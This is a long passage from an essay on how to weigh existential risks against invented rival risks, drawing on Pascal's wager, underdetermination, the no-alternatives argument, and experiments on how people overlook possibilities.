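The table compares two gods with two existential risks. "Backing" a god means worshipping it, and backing work on a risk means funding it. V, the value of preventing an existential catastrophe, is very large but finite. The entries for gods follow Saka's version, in which each god punishes the other's followers. The entries for risks show the difference from doing nothing.

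| Choice | God A exists | God B exists | Work on A would avert a catastrophe | Work on B would avert a catastrophe | Work on A would cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back A | +∞ | −∞ | +V | 0 | −V |
| Back B | −∞ | +∞ | 0 | +V | 0 |

If both gods have any probability at all, the expected value of worshipping A is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. It stays undefined even if A is a million times as probable as B. For the risks, let a, b and q be the probabilities of the last three columns. Then

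value of work on A = (a − q) × V

value of work on B = b × V.

The rival risk's probability, b, does not appear in the first line, so B competes with A for money but does not make work on A useless. Worshippers cannot split their devotion the way a donor splits a budget, because each god punishes the other's followers. Only q can make good work on A harmful, so the invented god who reverses Pascal's advice corresponds to a story in which the remedy backfires.

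One point in the critic's favour is that averting catastrophe A is worth less if something else will soon destroy humanity anyway. If A and 999 other independent catastrophes each have a 1% probability this century, humanity will almost certainly not survive it, and the expected value of the long future that work on A protects shrinks accordingly. The work is still worthwhile, and the reduction matters only if the other catastrophes are real threats. If each of the 999 has a probability of one in a billion, together they reduce the value of the work by about one part in a million.

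### When an invented rival is a good objection

An invented rival is a good objection to an argument that rests almost entirely on the size of the stake. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* gives an example of such an argument. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that buying him a pint will save humanity. Terrorists are preparing a plague, and the brewery, which also makes vaccines, needs another £2 for its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague one chance in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million. With 10 quadrillion future lives at stake, the pint saves ten lives in expectation, or a tenth of a life if humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early for some other reason.

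The stranger then warns him that every choice is like this. Driving to one shop takes him past an embassy, where he might run into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop has bright orange packaging, which might put some future leader who shops there in a reckless mood. The stranger answers that the two stories need not be equally plausible and that the smallest difference is enough to decide the choice. He is right that Pascal hasn't shown the stories to be equally plausible. But Pascal took only a minute to produce a rival that looks about as good as the original, and nobody has given him a reason to prefer either.

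Suppose we give a probability of one in a trillion to a made-up story in which an action that looks helpful destroys humanity. The pint had one chance in a quadrillion of saving humanity, so the expected harm is a thousand times the expected benefit. Greaves and MacAskill's billion dollars of work on AI had 1 chance in 100,000, so the same story reduces the expected benefit by only a ten-millionth. To cancel the rest, a critic needs evidence that the work is about as likely to backfire as to succeed.

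The philosopher Stephen Stich drew much the same distinction during the 1970s dispute over recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. A trade union spokesman had argued that if a runaway killer microbe had "even the smallest possibility of occurring", people should assume that it would occur. In *The Recombinant DNA Debate* (1978), Stich compared this argument with Pascal's wager. He wrote that abandoning the research might also lead to disaster if a change in the climate one day made it necessary to alter crops quickly to prevent a famine.

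Despite his imaginary famine, Stich did not dismiss the danger altogether. For an epidemic to start, an experiment would have to create a harmful microbe, which would then have to escape from the laboratory, survive in nature and compete with other microbes there. Scientists could measure the chances of escape and survival, and multiplying the two gives an upper limit on the probability of an epidemic. If each were 1 in 1,000, the limit would be 1 in a million. Anyone who disputes such an estimate has to dispute its parts, and inventing another disaster does not help. James Franklin makes a similar contrast in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, saying that safety engineers at nuclear power plants cannot indulge in the philosophers' habit of inventing gods with strange motives.

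It is harder to say how much evidence a danger needs before it no longer counts as invented. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, discuss rules that call for precautions before the science is settled. They report Neil Manson's objection that if the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies a precaution, then the possibility that the precaution itself causes a catastrophe counts against it. Requiring some evidence of harm avoids this problem, but nobody has said how much, and a demanding standard would make the rule useless in the uncertain cases people wanted it for.

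An argument isn't vulnerable just because it relies on a small probability. In a comment on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a reader who works in AI safety said that one person's influence on the risk may be vanishingly small even if the risk isn't. But the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such causes with voting, where one ballot hardly ever decides the result. Voters still have good reason to think that their votes make their candidate more likely to win, and a story about a magician who reverses the count is no reason not to vote.

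## What a failure to find alternatives shows

People can invent a weak rival to almost any claim in a minute. A critic who believes there are strong rivals that nobody has stated needs a better argument than that. Philosophers of science have argued about such unstated rivals since the nineteenth century. John Stuart Mill observed that two conflicting hypotheses sometimes account for all the known facts about equally well. He added that there are probably "a thousand more which are equally possible", but that our minds are not equipped to conceive of them.

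Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence does not settle which theory is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. A friend who knows this can work out that the shopper did not buy six oranges, but can't tell whether the shopper bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. More evidence may not help, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph. Scientists do much more than fit curves, though, so this does not prove that their theories have infinitely many serious rivals.

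The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave a more realistic example. Foucault had shown by experiment that light travels faster in air than in water, which counted against the theory that light is a stream of particles. Many people concluded that light must be a wave. Duhem replied that two hypotheses in physics are never the only two possible, and asked whether light might be something else. Physicists now think light consists of photons, which behave like both particles and waves.

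### The demand for a serious rival

Some philosophers have tried to show that every theory has a rival with exactly the same predictions. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at some constant speed. André Kukla constructed a rival to any theory by supposing that the theory is false but that everything we can observe happens as if it were true.

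These rivals are about as easy to invent as Cargile's infinite family of gods. A follower of Newton can decline to say how fast the universe is moving. Kukla's recipe resembles Descartes's evil demon, who might be deceiving us about everything, and it casts as much doubt on tables as on electrons.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that doubters have to make their case one theory at a time. Two theories that make the same predictions today may make different ones later, once scientists have better instruments or change their background assumptions. Even if the predictions always match, one theory may have better support, for example because it follows from a more general theory that has other evidence behind it. In 1993 Philip Kitcher told doubters more bluntly to "give us a rival explanation", and said we would then consider whether it is serious enough to shake our confidence.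 Shulman gives essentially the same reply to people who talk about thousands of other risks.

John Earman was less reassured. He thought a few real examples were enough to make us worry that similar ones exist everywhere and we just lack the imagination to find them. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers of science disagree, partly because the convincing examples all come from highly mathematical theories.

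Kitcher's demand is a sensible response to bare possibilities, since anyone who gave up a belief for each of them would soon believe nothing. But it gives no guidance on how confident to be while we wait for a rival. A failure to find one might mean that none exists or that people are bad at finding them.

### Kyle Stanford and the theories nobody had thought of

Kyle Stanford, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia entry, agrees that nobody has shown that most theories have rivals with identical predictions. But he thinks doubters never needed such rivals, because a rival with different predictions is just as threatening if today's evidence supports it equally well.

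He also concedes that nobody can name such rivals to today's best theories. His evidence that they exist comes from history. Aristotle's mechanics gave way to Descartes's, Descartes's to Newton's and Newton's to the theories physicists use now. Each time, much of the evidence for the old theory also supported its successor, which the old theory's defenders had never thought of. The same thing happened in the study of heredity. Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a theory in the late nineteenth century, and apparently none of them could conceive of the theory that would replace his. Stanford infers that scientists today are probably missing well-supported theories too. He calls this argument the New Induction.

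Van Fraassen had made a related point in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than any other theory they have. But they can only choose from the theories somebody has proposed, and their choice may be the best of a bad lot. To believe the theory they choose, they also need some reason to think the true theory is among those proposed.

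The bad-lot argument also applies to lists of existential risks. Suppose a researcher compares ten candidates and finds that the case for AI is the strongest. That is a reason to examine AI first, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous, because all ten cases might be poor. Shulman's reply has the same limit. Even if he is right that few risks have a case as good as the one for AI, that doesn't show how good the case is.

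### Would anyone have found the missing theories?

Stanford's argument is a problem for scientific realists, who think that successful theories are at least approximately true. Some, including Michael Devitt, reply that today's theories are much more successful than the discarded ones. Others defend only part of a theory, such as its mathematical structure, which may survive when the rest is replaced. Anjan Chakravartty has called the New Induction a red herring, but *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation* (Magnus, 2009) argues that it reveals something important about science.

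Dellsén's *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* gives the most useful reply for the dispute about risks. He starts with the example that never having seen a pink elephant is some evidence that none exist. How strong that evidence is depends on whether you would have seen one if they existed. An official scout's failure to find one after years of looking would be much better evidence.

Let a be the probability that a theory has no equally good rival, before we take any search into account. Let s be the probability that scientists would have found a rival if there were one, which Dellsén calls sensitivity. If they have found none, the probability that there is none rises to

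a / (a + (1 − s)(1 − a)).

Suppose that a, the prior probability that a theory has no rivals, is only 20%, because Stanford is right that most theories have had them. If s, the probability that a search would find a rival if one existed, is 90%, then a failed search raises the probability that the theory has no rivals to about 71%. A sceptic who is right about scientific theories in general can therefore still be wrong about one whose rivals people have searched for thoroughly without success.

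Nobody can measure sensitivity directly, but Dellsén suggests four signs of it. Scientists are more likely to find a rival theory if the subject is not too alien to ordinary thinking, they are willing to consider new theories, the field has many well-trained people, and they have had a long time to look. When James Clerk Maxwell proposed a rival to Augustin-Jean Fresnel's theory of light in 1855, a small community had known Fresnel's theory for less than forty years. A much larger and better-trained community has now known the photon theory for more than a century. So the fact that Fresnel's theory had an undiscovered rival is only weak evidence that the photon theory has one too.

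Newton's mechanics is an awkward exception, because many capable people worked with it for a very long time before Einstein replaced it. Dellsén answers that sensitivity was never meant to be a guarantee and that such cases are rare. That is fair, but the example shows that having many people work for a long time doesn't help much if they all have the same blind spot.

### The no-alternatives argument step by step

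Physicists have no direct experimental test of string theory, but some trust it partly because long efforts to find a good alternative have failed. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) asks whether such a failure can count as evidence. String theory doesn't predict whether physicists will find other theories, so the connection has to be indirect. The paper proposes that both the failure and the theory's chance of being right depend on how many alternatives exist. If there are few, scientists are more likely to find none, and the theory they already have is more likely to be right.

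Their model has four variables:

- T is the claim that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- Y is the number of alternatives that satisfy the theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make distinguishable predictions about future experiments.
- F is the observation that scientists have searched hard for an alternative and have not found one.
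- D is the difficulty of the problem, given how clever the scientists are and what resources they have.

They then make five assumptions:

1. If we already know the number of alternatives, learning that scientists found none doesn't change our confidence in the theory.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
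4. More alternatives never make the existing theory more likely to be adequate.
5. For at least two numbers of alternatives that we consider possible, the smaller number makes both a failed search and the adequacy of the theory strictly more likely.

From these they prove that P(T given F) is greater than P(T), so failing to find an alternative always raises the probability of the theory. The proof is short if we hold the difficulty fixed. Let y<sub>i</sub> be the probability that there are i alternatives, t<sub>i</sub> the probability that the theory is adequate if there are i, and f<sub>i</sub> the probability that the search fails if there are i. Then

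P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = the sum of y<sub>i</sub> y<sub>k</sub> (t<sub>i</sub> − t<sub>k</sub>)(f<sub>i</sub> − f<sub>k</sub>)

over every pair of numbers with i smaller than k. Neither bracket can be negative, because of the third and fourth assumptions, and the fifth makes both positive for at least one pair. The left-hand side is therefore above zero, which means that F raises the probability of T. A second theorem extends the result to people who think there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they are not certain of it.

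For example, suppose a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or nine. It has an 80% chance of being adequate if there are none and a 10% chance if there are nine, so the chance that it is adequate is 45% before anyone searches. If scientists would miss all nine alternatives half the time, a failed search raises this to about 57%. If they would miss all nine 95% of the time, it rises only to about 46%.

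To count alternatives, Dawid and colleagues also need to decide when two theories are different. They mostly leave this to scientists, but they say that a new mechanism or explanation makes a new theory, while a new value for a parameter does not. Physicists didn't know the mass of the Higgs particle before they found it, but they did not treat each possible mass as a separate theory. This would be a good rule for existential risks too, and it is more precise than Shulman's "reasonable granularity". Engineered pandemics would count once, however many viruses somebody might modify, because the mechanism is the same.

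### How much does the theorem prove?

The theorem guarantees an increase but not its size. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) acknowledged on Oxford University Press's blog that it may be substantial or tiny. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objected that the formal argument can't guarantee more than a negligible increase, and concluded that Dawid's larger project of supporting theories without experiments would have to succeed without the argument in this form. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied that the argument is significant on assumptions plausible in a successful field. Both can be right, because the increase may be significant in particular fields even if the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is.

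A failed search also supports the idea that the problem is too hard. In the example above, suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that scientists would be certain to find one of the nine alternatives if it were easy and to miss them all if it were hard. If the alternatives exist, scientists would still miss them half the time, so the failed search raises the probability of the theory from 45% to 57%, as before. It also raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 67%.

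Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, accepts that scientists may fail to find alternatives because they haven't been diligent or clever enough. To rule this out, he looks at the field's record. If earlier theories that seemed to have no alternatives usually passed their tests, scientists in that field are probably good at judging when alternatives are few. Physicists had trusted the general idea behind the Higgs particle since the 1980s, partly because they could find no substitute, and experiments confirmed it in 2012. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) also treats a failed search as significant only when combined with other evidence of this kind.

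Researchers cannot build that sort of record for existential risks. If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it, and a century without extinction doesn't show that a 1% estimate was wrong. Researchers therefore need other evidence that their searches were thorough.

van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, attacks the fourth assumption. Scientists do not choose theories at random, so there is no obvious reason why a theory should become less probable merely because others exist. Anyone who thinks that only observations of the world can support a theory will reject this assumption, so the proof begs the question against them.

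Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample with ten equally likely hypotheses, the first five of which imply some background belief. Ruling out the first makes the background belief less likely, which is supposed to make the other four that imply it less likely too. But the background belief became less likely only because the first hypothesis was ruled out, so lowering the other four as well counts the same evidence twice. If we count it once, each of the nine remaining hypotheses rises from 10% to about 11%, as the fourth assumption requires. The more general objection is stronger, and it matters a great deal for risks.

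### How much a failed search for other risks should count

The first half of the argument, from a failed search to a small number of alternatives, carries over to existential risks fairly easily. Suppose we start at even odds between two hypotheses. The first is that there are many risks comparable to A that nobody has listed, and the second is that there are none. A group of researchers then searches and finds nothing new. If a serious search would miss the existing rivals 10% of the time, the probability that there are many falls to

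(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 9%.

If they made only a token search, which would miss the rivals 90% of the time, it falls to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%.

A failure to find alternatives is therefore stronger evidence that few exist when the search is better. For people with different starting views, the table gives the probability that many comparable alternatives exist after a search has found none.

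| Chance that the search misses existing rivals | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% | 89% |

Someone who starts out 90% sure that many alternatives exist can reasonably end up undecided after a serious search finds none. But someone who has seen only token searches has little reason to change their mind, whatever they believed at first.

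Several weak searches can add up to a strong one. If rivals exist and the searches are independent, 22 searches that each have a 90% chance of missing them have only about a 10% chance of all missing them. But if there is a 50% chance that recognising the rivals would take knowledge nobody has yet, the chance that every search misses them can't fall below 50%, however many there are. Someone who started out 50% confident that rivals exist should then stay at least 33% confident, even after every search fails. People in experiments also overlook many possibilities without noticing, so a searcher's sense of having been thorough is weak evidence that they were.

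The number of rivals also matters. Suppose a search has a 1% chance of finding any particular candidate, independently of the others. It would miss all of 3 candidates 97% of the time, but it would miss all of 1,000 only about once in 23,000 tries. On average it would find ten of the thousand, so finding only one or two would still be strong evidence against there being thousands. A quick search that finds nothing can therefore be good evidence against thousands of rivals but almost no evidence against three. If people did search, a critic who thinks they missed thousands of rivals needs to explain what hid nearly all of them at once, such as a shared blind spot.

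People who make the parity argument usually say that it is easy to build an equally good case for almost anything. If so, a few days of effort should produce several such cases, and a failure to produce any after trying is strong evidence that the claim is false. A critic can instead say, in the spirit of Stanford, that rival cases exist but are very hard to conceive. The failure to find them is then much weaker evidence against the critic, but the critic can no longer object that arguments of this kind are easy to make.

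By Dellsén's standards, the search for existential risks looks weaker than the search for rivals to the photon theory. Few people study existential risk as a whole, they started recently, and they have to think about technologies that don't exist yet. On the other hand, a rival to the photon theory has to fit a huge body of precise measurements, while a rival to A only needs a case as good as the case for A, which critics say is not very good.

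Shulman wanted the critics to produce the alternatives, but advocates have reason to look for them too. Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, assumes that every theory has logically possible alternatives, but thinks they give us reason for caution only once somebody has developed them at least to some extent. He agrees with Kitcher on this, but he also thinks scientists should construct as many alternatives as they can, even to a theory they trust, because a developed alternative can suggest tests and reveal weaknesses that nobody would otherwise notice. An advocate who has tried hard to build equally good cases for other risks, and failed, has much better evidence than one who has waited for a critic to do it.

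### New theories replace old ones, but new risks add to them

The second half of the no-alternatives argument is harder to apply to existential risks. If two theories of light contradict each other, at most one can be right, so every serious rival lowers the probability of the theory we have. Existential risks don't exclude each other. Discovering that an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity does not make an asteroid strike less likely. The fourth assumption therefore has no justification here, which makes van Basshuysen's doubt about it decisive. A failed search for other risks can show that few are comparable to A, but this alone does not make A more probable.

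Stanford's historical examples also give critics only limited support. One unconceived rival is enough to overturn a scientific theory, and his examples usually involve one or a few, but the parity argument needs thousands. The evidence of the time also already supported Stanford's rival theories. In 1890, before anyone had discovered radioactivity, no list of dangers could have included nuclear war. But nobody then had the evidence to argue for it, so people had not overlooked a comparable candidate. Nuclear war became a comparable candidate when physicists learned more about atoms. The example suggests that today's lists will turn out to be incomplete, but not that people could already make thousands of equally good cases.

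An incomplete list of dangers is a reason to worry more rather than less. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) observes that standard decision theory works from a list of known possibilities and does not try to account for ones nobody has thought of. Someone estimating total existential risk can at least add a catch-all, "some danger not on the list", and give it a probability. If the listed risks come to 5% and the catch-all is an independent 2%, the total is about 7%, and the risk from a listed danger A is unchanged.

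Unlisted alternatives would lower the probability of A only if they showed that the argument for A was unreliable. A harmless alternative would show this if the case for its being dangerous were as good as the case for A. But someone would have to name the alternative first, because nobody can investigate whether an unstated danger is harmless or whether the case for it is as good as the case for A.

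## Why an alternative may never be produced

Nobody in the 2019 thread named a danger with as strong a case as AI or engineered pandemics, and neither did Pinker or Narayanan and Kapoor. Perhaps no such danger exists. It is also possible that nobody has looked properly, that people looked and missed it, or that recognising it would take science nobody has done yet. Someone may even have found one and decided it was too dangerous to publish. Each explanation leads us to expect something different.

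| Why nobody has produced a rival | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| No comparable rival exists | Separate teams keep listing the same few dangers, and whatever else they add has a weaker case |
| Nobody looked | The first serious search quickly finds new dangers |
| People looked badly | Separate lists have little in common, and newcomers find dangers that seem obvious afterwards |
| Nobody can conceive of it yet | New dangers join the list only after new discoveries |
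| People who know of it keep quiet | Unexplained gaps in published research, or precautions whose purpose nobody will discuss |

The overlap between lists is especially useful for estimating how many dangers are missing from all of them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Similarly, if two teams work independently and list n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> dangers, with m in common, the number that such teams could find is roughly n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub> / m. Two lists of 12 suggest a total of 16 if they share nine entries and 144 if they share one. The estimate will be too low if both teams have read the same books. It also leaves out any danger that nobody can yet conceive of or is willing to disclose.

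### The car that will not start

In the best-known experiment on overlooked possibilities, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, *Fault Trees*) gave college students a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to set out the ways a system can fail. It showed why a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 such failures each branch causes.

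Some students saw a diagram with three of the named branches missing. They should have moved those branches' share into "all other problems". The table gives the results from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), including those for professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience.

| Participants | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share they should have given |
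|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The figures in the last column come from the people who saw the full diagram. Those students gave 7.8% to other problems and 39% to starting, ignition and mischief, a total of 46.8%. The students who never saw these three branches gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. The mechanics did somewhat better than the students but still gave "all other problems" less than half of what they should have.

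A second study had the same result. It also found that people given a shortened diagram thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. This suggests that someone working from a short list of existential risks may underestimate the total risk as well as the risk from the dangers left off the list.

Most of the experiment's groups were small, and the "correct" shares are other people's guesses rather than records from a garage. Part of the effect may also come from unclear labels. A student who hasn't overlooked corroded cables may still put them under "battery" because there is no branch for the starting system. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others: that people fail to think of the missing causes, and that they trust the researchers to have listed everything important. Unclear labels and failure to think of causes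 both contributed, but trust in the researchers did not explain the result.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when it was split into two. Somebody who divides engineered pandemics into accidents and attacks may therefore make them seem more dangerous without adding any evidence.

### Short lists that feel complete

The students and mechanics were judging somebody else's list, but Charles Gettys, a psychologist at the University of Oklahoma, spent six years studying people who had to make their own. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes an early study in which the researchers chose the three most plausible explanations for each problem. Only about 20% of the participants thought of all three, although 92% thought of at least one.

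Gettys's colleague Thomas Mehle then gave mechanics and amateurs written descriptions of faulty cars and asked them to think aloud about the causes. The amateurs named an average of 3.43 causes per problem and the mechanics 3.36. When Mehle pooled everyone's answers and removed the illogical ones, he had 17.8 causes per problem, and a mathematical model suggested that about 21.5 were possible. The participants were also far too confident in their short lists. If all their probability estimates had been right, the causes on the pooled list would have had a total probability of 504%.

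Gettys found the same pattern when people looked for solutions. Students suggested ways to solve their university's parking shortage, with no time limit. The typical student had 11.2 ideas, of which two or three were good enough to consider seriously. The pooled list contained 25 ideas of that quality. In later studies, participants guessed they had missed between 2.5 and 5 good ideas, when they had missed 20 or more. Offering up to $1 for each good idea made little difference.

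Some people are good at producing alternatives. Graduate students who were unusually good at thinking of many different kinds of answer came close to the best possible score. Gettys recommended choosing people with this ability, training them to analyse the problem and having them work separately before pooling their lists. Groups that talked while they worked did much worse than the same number of people working alone.

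Shulman complained that people exaggerate how many alternatives they haven't seen. Gettys's participants instead underestimated how many they had missed, so the experiments are a reason to distrust anyone who feels sure that a list of existential risks is complete. But they give little support to the claim that thousands of risks are missing. Mehle's participants missed about five out of six possible causes, and the students missed about nine out of ten good ideas. If researchers with a list of ten existential risks did equally badly, the full list would have between 60 and 100 entries.

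That comparison is very rough. Existential risk is a less familiar subject than parking, and a pooled list can include only what somebody in the group thought of. But Mehle could not tell how many of the missed causes were plausible, so fewer of them may have been worth adding. The pooled list also contained 83% of the causes that Mehle thought possible, even though each person had found less than a fifth. Researchers can therefore make up for what others miss, but only if they don't all start from the same few books.

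Engineers have also missed dangers in real systems. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where the cables for separate safety systems ran close together and one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. The designers of the DC-10 airliner didn't realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. Both groups were trained to look for such problems but learned about them from accidents, and people studying extinction can't wait for an accident to reveal what they missed.

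### Details make a possibility seem likelier

People judge a possibility more likely when someone spells out what it includes. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "An accident" and "a traffic accident, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but people usually give the longer description a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler call spelling out a description in this way "unpacking". Unpacking the alternatives to a hypothesis makes the hypothesis seem less likely.

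Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the idea by describing a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. They gave these three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these cover the same diagnoses as the first group's "none of the above". The probability given to gastroenteritis was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

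This might only mean that the longer list reminded doctors of diseases they had forgotten, which would be an improvement. In another experiment there was nothing to forget. Fifty-two expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had had a heart attack. Each of them estimated the probability of one outcome, and the averages were:

- 14% for dying in hospital
- 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year
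- 55% for living between one and ten years
- 69% for living more than ten years.

One of these outcomes must happen, so the figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. Each group gave too much weight to the outcome it was shown and too little to the ones it had to imagine.

To check whether people simply overrate whatever they are asked about, Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half estimated the probability that the man would survive his hospital stay, averaging 78%, and half estimated the probability that he would die there, averaging 21%. These add up to 99%, so the excess appeared when a specific outcome was weighed against a vague group of others, but not when there were only two clear possibilities. Spelling out possibilities also changed decisions. When 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache, 32%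 of those who saw five possible diagnoses wanted a brain scan, compared with 20% of those who saw only sinusitis.

A detailed story can even seem more likely than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, asked some professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although relations are suspended in every case where both events happen.

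These results suggest that people can misjudge the arguments on both sides. A critic who mentions "thousands of other things" has described none of them, so listeners will probably give them too little weight. An advocate who describes exactly how AI or a virus could end humanity may persuade people partly through the details, though each one makes the whole story less probable. If a critic does describe an alternative, people may overrate that too. The feeling that one case is stronger than another is therefore unreliable unless both are equally detailed.

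In the car experiment, anyone who gave too little to "all other problems" had to give too much to something else, because the shares added up to 100. Estimates for different existential risks don't have to add up to a fixed total, so researchers who underrate the catch-all haven't necessarily overrated AI. Checking whether they have requires comparing the catastrophe with the ways it might not happen. Advocates have described the routes to disaster at length, but they could also describe a laboratory that notices the fault during testing, a takeover that fails halfway or a remnant of humanity that recovers. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly recommend that doctors compare a diagnosis with specific alternatives instead of a vague remainder.

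### Who develops the arguments

Advocates spend years developing arguments about dangers they already believe in, but hardly anyone does this for a danger that seems silly. Advocates of AI risk have developed their case through books, conferences and thousands of objections, while a rival argument made up for a forum comment gets a paragraph. The rival argument would look worse even if the two had started out equally good.

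Funding has been similarly uneven. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) report that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of this research, had given $196 million to work on risks from AI, some of them not existential, and $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Projects on global catastrophic risks more generally had received $37 million. Most of this money was presumably for reducing dangers rather than looking for new ones, but people who wanted to study AI or pandemics could find support more easily.

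Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the people who estimate AI risk are unrepresentative too. Many AI researchers join the field because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear that it will go badly. Narayanan and Kapoor think that giving a high probability of doom has become a way for AI safety researchers to show commitment. They also suspect that people worried about AI are more likely to take up forecasting, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. They concede that this doesn't make any individual forecaster biased.

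Their argument is about estimates of AI risk, but the same selection could affect the search for alternatives. People who joined a field because of AI will be good at finding new arguments about AI and may not be very curious about anything else. They may also be hard to dissuade. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a 2022 tournament in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about existential risk. Few changed their minds, even though the tournament offered money for being persuasive.

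The results of that tournament also suggest that the selection has limits. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38%. The forecasters' figure would probably be higher if forecasting mainly attracted people who already feared AI, though selection may still have raised it.

The case for AI risk may also be more polished partly because it was better to begin with. Some people chose to work on AI because the early case, though rough, impressed them more than the early cases for other dangers. To test this, a capable team could spend a year working on a neglected danger to see how much the case for it improves.

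Cremer and Kemp think the field's assumptions are too narrow as well. Its most influential framework, which they call the techno-utopian approach, combines strong longtermism with transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Transhumanists see value in people becoming radically enhanced or even digital beings, and total utilitarians favour whatever future contains the most well-being. Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold this combination of views and that relying on it can distort which risks researchers notice. Alternatives exist but get much less attention. A 2018 framework by Liu and colleagues covers what makes humanity vulnerable and exposed, as well as the hazards themselves. By May 2021 it had 24 citations, compared with 1,046 for two of Bostrom's papers, though Cremer and Kemp admit the comparison is imperfect.

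Unusual assumptions can also add candidates to the list of existential risks. Under the techno-utopian definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology. Most people would not call that a disaster. With broader assumptions, the field might add some dangers and drop others, so the list would not necessarily get longer.

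Critics have a motive to build a case for some absurd danger that is as good as the case for AI risk, because it would give them a very strong objection and probably a widely read essay. But a critic may reasonably think this a waste of time. A critic who found a really good case might also come to believe it and argue for it, but then the danger would no longer be missing from the list. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson describes confirmation bias as building a one-sided case without realising it, and critics can do this as easily as advocates.

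None of this refutes the case for AI risk, or for any rival, because we can check a published argument whatever its author's motives were. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that a view isn't wrong just because few people share it. Unequal search mostly weakens the inference that no good rival exists because nobody has produced one, since we can't check arguments that nobody has made.

### Dangers that people keep to themselves

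Someone who discovers a new way to destroy humanity has a good reason not to tell anyone. A biologist who notices that a common technique could produce a much worse plague should not post it on a forum to support a claim about how many risks there are.

People also keep quiet to avoid alarm. In the 1970s, leading researchers on recombinant DNA told the public about the remote risk that newly created organisms might escape. According to Slovic and colleagues, they soon regretted it. Others praised their sense of responsibility at first, but the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and critics ended up vilifying the scientists. Researchers who remember such an episode may not mention a danger they consider very unlikely. But the dangers they omit for this reason would mostly be weak candidates, not comparable to AI or engineered pandemics.

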